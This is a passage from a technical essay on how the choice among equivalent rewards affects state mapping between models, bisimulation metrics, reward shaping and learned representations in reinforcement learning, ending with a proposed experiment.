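Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, scale each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 before adding, and derive this rule from weakened versions of Arrow's axioms for collective choice. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues instead for giving everyone's utility the same variance, as the most plausible way to give all individuals an equal say. *Fair Utilitarianism* describes Harsanyi's alternative, in which people choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing whose life they will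 lead. Harsanyi assumed that they would then all have the same preferences, which many have disputed.

The first two proposals have the deleted-state problem. If Alice's worst option is removed, her remaining utilities stretch to fill the scale from 0 to 1, and all the differences between them count for more. This violates Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens quote an argument that this condition must be dropped, because evidence that one person prefers x to y more strongly than another prefers y to x must come partly from comparisons with other options. State v provides such evidence about s1. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post on choosing units for utilities, reports that a normalisation that leads to efficient outcomes can satisfy independence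 only if it lets one person dictate. That result is about choosing outcomes, so it doesn't apply directly to matching states, but the two-action argument above faces the same obstacle.

The veil of ignorance suggests a better remedy than any of the normalisations, which is to find a choice that spans both models. Suppose an agent were indifferent between preventing a mistake in s1 for certain and preventing a mistake in the copy of s1 with probability one half. The mistake in the copy would then count for twice as much, which would fix a common unit for the two models. The combined model contains no such choice because it has no transitions between its halves. The choice may be purely imaginary for two people, but such evidence seems easier to get when one agent is replacing its model of one world, since it may already have preferences about things that appear in both models.

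### Mapping states without rewards

De Blanc avoids the unit problem by matching states before considering utility. Both models have hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state at random, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. The two models have the same actions and possible readings. A map φ assigns to each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one, and a second map ψ goes the other way. De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse.

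1. Start from a state of the new model, translate it with φ, apply the old model's transitions for some action, and translate the result back with ψ. The outcome should be close to the new model's own prediction.
2. Do the same from each state of the old model, passing through the new one.
3. Check that translated states also give nearly the right sensor readings, in both directions.
4. Add up all the mismatches, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another. Adjust φ and ψ in small steps to reduce the total.
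5. Define the utility of each new state as the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it.

In de Blanc's corridor, the sensors show whether the agent is at the left end, the right end or neither. Ten runs from random starting maps reached several different local optima. In the best one, the ends of the five-position corridor map to the ends of the four-position corridor, the second and fourth positions map to the two inner positions, and the middle position splits almost evenly between them. The right-hand end gets a utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as desired.

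The method uses utilities only in the last step, so doubling the old utilities doubles the new ones and leaves φ unchanged. It starts from a single utility function, so it doesn't have to reconcile different units of utility. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it isn't tractable for large models.

Leaving out reward also changes which states correspond. If both corridors give a reward of 1 per step at the right-hand end, with γ = 0.5, no two states are bisimilar. The right-hand ends could match only if their neighbours did, and so on leftwards, until the left end of the short corridor had to match both the first and second positions of the long one. This is impossible because those two positions lie at different distances from the reward. The metric puts the right-hand ends only about 0.01 apart. It pairs the middle of the five positions with the second of the four, at a distance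 of 0.04, because both are two steps from the reward. De Blanc's map instead splits the middle position because it lies equally far from both visible ends. For an agent that cares only about the reward, the metric's pairing seems more useful.

The five-state example is harder for de Blanc's method. Every action leads to u, so the transitions are enough to match only u. The other states have to be matched by their sensor readings. If s1, t and v gave the same reading, a map that sent s1 to t or v would score as well as the correct one. Treating the rewards as sensor readings would separate these states, but the match would again depend on the zero and unit of the reward scale.

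### When the new model has no reward yet

De Blanc's agent has no utility function for its new model and has to construct one. It can't yet use the combined model, because R₂ is missing, and bisimulation can't determine R₂. Take any map that sends each new state to one old state and agrees with the transitions. If each new state is given the rewards of its old counterpart, the two are bisimilar. In the five-state example, the new s1 could be mapped to the old s1, t or v, and each choice would pass the bisimulation test because the rewards were copied to match. The map therefore has to come from other evidence, such as transitions and sensors, and the views about reward differ on what the map should carry over.

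Someone who holds that the stated reward should decide can give each new state the average of the old rewards under φ, which keeps their zero and unit. The choice among equivalent rewards can still matter if φ fits the transitions only approximately. Suppose an observer of the short corridor inferred the version of the reward shaped by a potential of −4 at the right-hand end. Stepping into that end then earns −2, staying there earns 3 and leaving earns 5, and moving right is still optimal everywhere. In the long corridor, φ gives the middle position an average of 0 and −2 for moving right, which is −1, and the next step earns −2. From the middle, going to the end and staying there is worth −1 − 1 + 1.5 = −0.5, while wandering among the three left-hand positions is worth 0, so the agent never goes to the end as it was meant to. Translating the original reward and the potential separately,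 and then applying the shaping formula to the new transitions, would have avoided this.

Sending the advantages instead works well in the corridor. Moving right has an advantage of 0 in every old position and moving left has a negative one, so moving right also has the higher average everywhere. The map can be less precise because it only has to find the right class for each new state, so it does no harm if the sensors can't distinguish s1 from t. But stored advantages can lead to the wrong choice of action if the new model also changes the effects of actions.

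The 0/−1 reward works with the least precise map, since the map can confuse s1, s2, t and v without harm. It is also the least useful reward when the map is uncertain. If φ splits a new state evenly between v and an old state where a is better than b by 1, the average advantages favour b, but the 0/−1 reward gives a tie, as it did for the agent with too little memory to tell two such states apart.

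## Whether the choice matters when states are learned from data

All the partitions so far came from known models with a short list of states. A robot that learns from camera images has no such list. It sees a different image at almost every step, so it has to learn which images it can treat alike. Some systems use a bisimulation metric for this. Rewards with the same optimal policies can have very different metrics, but a network only approximates a metric, so the learned metrics might not preserve the differences.

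The system trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn each observation x into a list of numbers e(x), its embedding. It takes two recorded steps, which start from x₁ and x₂ and earn rewards r₁ and r₂, and adjusts the encoder to shrink the square of

‖e(x₁) − e(x₂)‖ − |r₁ − r₂| − γW

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the next embeddings that a learned model of the dynamics predicts. If this reaches zero for every pair, the distances between embeddings satisfy the metric's equation. Most systems use the single-policy variant, because finding the largest difference over all actions is hard when actions are continuous.

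The reward enters only through |r₁ − r₂|, but using observed rewards there changes one earlier result. S'-redistribution doesn't change the exact metric, but it can change the distances learned from observed rewards. Suppose it replaces a reward of 2 with 4 for reaching g and 0 for reaching h, where g and h are equally likely, as in the earlier example. The rewards in two recordings of that action then differ by 4 half the time. The average difference is therefore 2 instead of 0, so training pushes apart two images of the same state.

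### Sparse rewards and reward scale

Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, showed how the size of the embeddings depends on the reward. Put a weight c_R on the reward difference and c_T on the Wasserstein term, and let D be the largest distance between any two states. D is at most c_R times the largest reward difference plus c_T · D, so

D ≤ c_R/(1 − c_T) · (the largest difference between the average rewards that the policy earns in two states)

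With the common choices c_R = 1 and c_T = γ = 0.99, rewards that differ by at most 1 allow distances up to 100. If all rewards are the same, every distance is 0. An agent that has not yet found a rare reward may therefore give all states the same embedding, which makes it harder to learn a policy that finds the reward. Embeddings can also explode if the dynamics model predicts embeddings outside the range of the real ones. Training then stretches the distances to match, and the next predictions lie even farther out.

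Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong tried three remedies on an earlier algorithm, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). They capped the length of the embeddings at half the bound for the full range of rewards, added a bonus reward for steps that the dynamics model predicted badly, and trained the encoder to reveal which action led from one state to the next. In one test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart and was rewarded only when the pole was within 0.12 degrees of upright, 1% of the usual range. DBC struggled, while Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm without a bisimulation metric, solved the task. With the cap alone, DBC did as well as Soft Actor-Critic. When the observations also contained irrelevant random numbers, Soft Actor-Critic failed too, but DBC with the cap and the bonus succeeded.

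Shaping could also prevent this collapse. In the five-position corridor with a reward at the right-hand end, an agent that hasn't reached that end has seen only rewards of 0. If the reward is shaped with potentials of 1 to 5 from left to right and γ = 0.5, the first three steps to the right earn 0, −0.5 and −1, so the positions start to separate before the agent finds the end.

Zang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing the Pitfalls of Bisimulation-based Representations in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward scale can determine whether agents that learn from a fixed dataset succeed or fail. One of the two methods they tested, SimSR, uses the cosine distance between embeddings, which they treat as at most 1. With the usual weights, however, the metric can reach 100 times the range of the rewards. They therefore rescaled rewards to run from 0 to 1 and set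 c_R to 1 − γ, which lowers the metric's maximum to 1. They advise against a smaller c_R because it loosens the bound on errors in value.

Without this rescaling, SimSR failed on almost all of the twelve datasets from simulated robots. With it, SimSR did about as well as TD3BC, the algorithm it was built on. The other method, MICo, has no upper limit on distances, and rescaling could make it worse. These differences come entirely from the learning method, because rescaling every reward in a single MDP never changes the exact partition.

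Rescaling rewards could also make large potentials harmful. A potential of 1,000 in s2 stretches the range of rewards in the five-state example from 5 to 1,005. After rescaling, the difference of 2 between the rewards for b in s1 and in v shrinks to about 0.002, which a network could easily fail to detect. The learned partition might then merge s1 and v, which the exact partition would keep apart.

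Missing data can leave the metric undetermined whatever the reward. Zang and colleagues give the example of two recorded states with zero reward, where the data contain no transitions out of their next states. The network can then assign the two states any distance C and still satisfy the equation, as long as it places their next states C/γ apart.

### Metrics that supply the potential

Some methods do the reverse and use a bisimulation metric to shape the reward. One is LIBERTY, from *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The potential of a state is its distance d from the starting state s₀, so a step from s to s' earns a bonus of γd(s',s₀) − d(s,s₀). The metric has a third term, the difference between the actions that a network infers from each state and its successor. This term is meant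 to stop the agent collecting bonuses for changes it didn't cause, such as monsters wandering through a video game.

Wang and colleagues say that this potential approximates the absolute value of V*, which would make it good for learning. They prove only the usual bound on differences in value, which is weaker. In the example of lasting health and lasting illness, suppose the agent starts in x and chooses at random. Without the third term, p and q are both at distance 2 from x, so stepping to either earns the same bonus of 1, although their optimal values are 2 and −2. The bonus gives the agent a reason to leave x but no reason to choose p over q.

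LIBERTY still had the best score in 9 of 12 tests where simulated robots received their accumulated reward only every 10 or 40 steps. On a running task with a 10-step delay, it scored 2,973, compared with 2,467 for the best rival. Without the third term it scored 1,783, so an ordinary bisimulation metric does not explain the advantage.

*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* defines the potential as the current step's distance from an average instead of from the starting state. The average is taken over the predicted rewards and next embeddings in a batch of recorded steps. The reward predictions include random noise, which keeps distances above zero when the real rewards are all zero. The method had the highest success rate on five of six robot-arm tasks, including one where it reached 98.4% and the next best method reached 65.0%.

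The proof that this potential preserves optimal policies assumes that the potential is a fixed function of the state, but it also depends on the action. Shaping therefore subtracts different amounts from the values of different actions. In s1, b is better than a by 1. If the potential for b were 2 higher than for a, a would look better by 1. A potential that changes only as the metric improves is less worrying, because the value estimates can adjust once it stops changing.

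Both methods also explored well with no task reward. LIBERTY reached about 72% of the regions in the running task, against 69% for the best rival, and the 2026 method covered 87% of one maze, against 71%. Shaping theory can't explain this, because with no task reward and a fixed potential, every policy has the same return and the agent has no reason to explore.

Part of the explanation may be that episodes end. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that after H steps the shaped return contains γᴴΦ(s_H), where s_H is the last state. The maze episodes lasted 50 steps with γ = 0.99. If training treats the last state as terminal, the return includes about 60% of that state's potential, which rewards the agent for finishing far from the average. The changing potential may also help.

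A metric that supplies the potential should not use the shaped reward. The algorithm in *Task-Aware Exploration* learns the metric from predictions of the environment's reward and uses the shaped reward only in the part that chooses and evaluates actions. Wang and colleagues likewise define their metric with the original reward. The bonus can still affect either metric indirectly, by changing the agent's behaviour and therefore the data it collects.

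If the metric did use the shaped reward, it might never converge. Suppose the potential is each state's distance from u, and a state z has a single action, which earns −1 and leads to u. The distance from z to u is 1 at first. Shaping with that potential lowers the reward in z to −2, which raises the distance to 2. The next update raises it to 3, and so on without limit. If the action earned 1 instead, the distance would alternate between 1 and 0. Smaller updates would dampen the alternation but not stop the growth.

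Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong included their bonus in the metric. The bonus depends on errors in predicting embeddings, so the embeddings affect the reward that trains them. They capped the bonus, at 0.1 in the simpler tasks, and expected it to shrink as predictions improved.

### Fast learning and merging

Canonaco and colleagues explain why V* is a good potential for learning quickly. Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. If the estimates start at zero, the initial error is the largest absolute value of V* without shaping and of V* − Φ with it. In the five-state example, this bound guarantees an error below 0.1 after six rounds without shaping, and after four with a potential within 1 of V* in every state. In Q-learning, shaping has the same effect as using the potential as the initial value estimates. In methods that adjust a policy directly, the potential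 acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from each return to make the updates less noisy.

Nobody knows V* in advance, so Canonaco and colleagues solve a simplified version of the task and use its optimal values as the potential. In a maze with eight rooms, the simplified version records only which room the agent is in. Q-learning was faster with this potential than without it.

The exact V* also gives the coarsest partition under ordinary bisimulation, but an approximation with an error small enough for fast learning may not merge any states, because merging needs the error to be the same throughout each class, whatever its size. With γ = 0.99, a potential within 0.1 of V* everywhere can leave a distance of about 40 between states that should merge, by the earlier bound on how far a potential can move states. The potential that is 4 in t and 0 elsewhere is 3 too low in v but still merges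 as many states as V* does.

The single-policy metrics in most learning systems raise a more serious problem. Under the advantage form, an optimal policy earns an expected reward of 0 in every state. The bound on D then makes every distance 0, so the metric merges all states, including those that need different actions. For example, v has rewards (0,3), and the earlier extra state y has rewards (1,0). Under the original reward, an optimal policy earns 3 in v and 1 in y, so their distance is 2. Shaping with V* reduces that distance to 0, although b is optimal in v and a is optimal in y. The potential that makes learning fastest could therefore leave the encoder with nothing to learn from, unless the metric keeps using the original reward.

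### An experiment on equivalent rewards

None of these studies tests whether shaping the metric's reward changes the learned states. Zang and colleagues vary that reward's scale. *Task-Aware Exploration* comes closest, with two comparisons. The first compares measuring distance from the average, from a random state and from the starting state, and the average works best on all three tasks tested. This changes the potential but not the metric's reward. The second compares using predicted and actual rewards in the metric. Predicted rewards work better on most tasks, but the two kinds of reward don't differ by a potential.

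A direct test could start with the five-state example. Each state would appear as many different images with irrelevant backgrounds, so that the encoder has something to merge. All encoders would train on the same recordings, which cover both actions in every state, and would differ only in the reward used in |r₁ − r₂|. The theory predicts the following numbers of classes.

| Reward used by the metric | Metric over all actions | Metric for the random policy | Metric for an optimal policy |
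|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Original times 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Φ(s2) = 2, zero elsewhere | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Φ = value of the random policy | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Φ = V* | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The single-policy metrics collapse to zero when the potential is that policy's own value function. For those two columns, the recorded rewards should be averaged over the policy's actions, because differences between individual actions would otherwise keep the distances between states above zero.

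Learned distances are never exactly zero, so the experimenter needs a rule for when two states have merged. One option is to count them as merged if their images are no farther apart than different images of a single state. The experimenter can then compare any two encoders on the ten pairs of states. Encoders trained with the original reward and the V* version should differ on two pairs (s1 with t and s2 with t) under the metric over all actions, and on nine under the metric for an optimal policy.

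Some disagreement will come from chance, so each version needs several runs with different random starting weights. Shaping also changes the size of the rewards, so scale needs a separate control. Where the metric doesn't collapse, the experimenter can adjust c_R until the average distance matches across versions. Another control could use a metric that ignores reward, such as the action-based one in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024), because its partition should not depend on the choice of reward.

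A second stage would freeze each encoder and train an agent on its embeddings with the original reward. The task should then include y, because b is optimal in all five original states, so an agent could act optimally in them even if the encoder gave them all the same embedding. A larger task with random transitions could also test S'-redistribution.

If encoders trained on different rewards differ no more than encoders trained on the same reward, the choice of reward makes little practical difference for that kind of network. This is plausible because Luo and colleagues found that the metric's training objective contributed little to filtering out noise. If the results match the table, designers will have to choose the metric's reward as carefully as the agent's.
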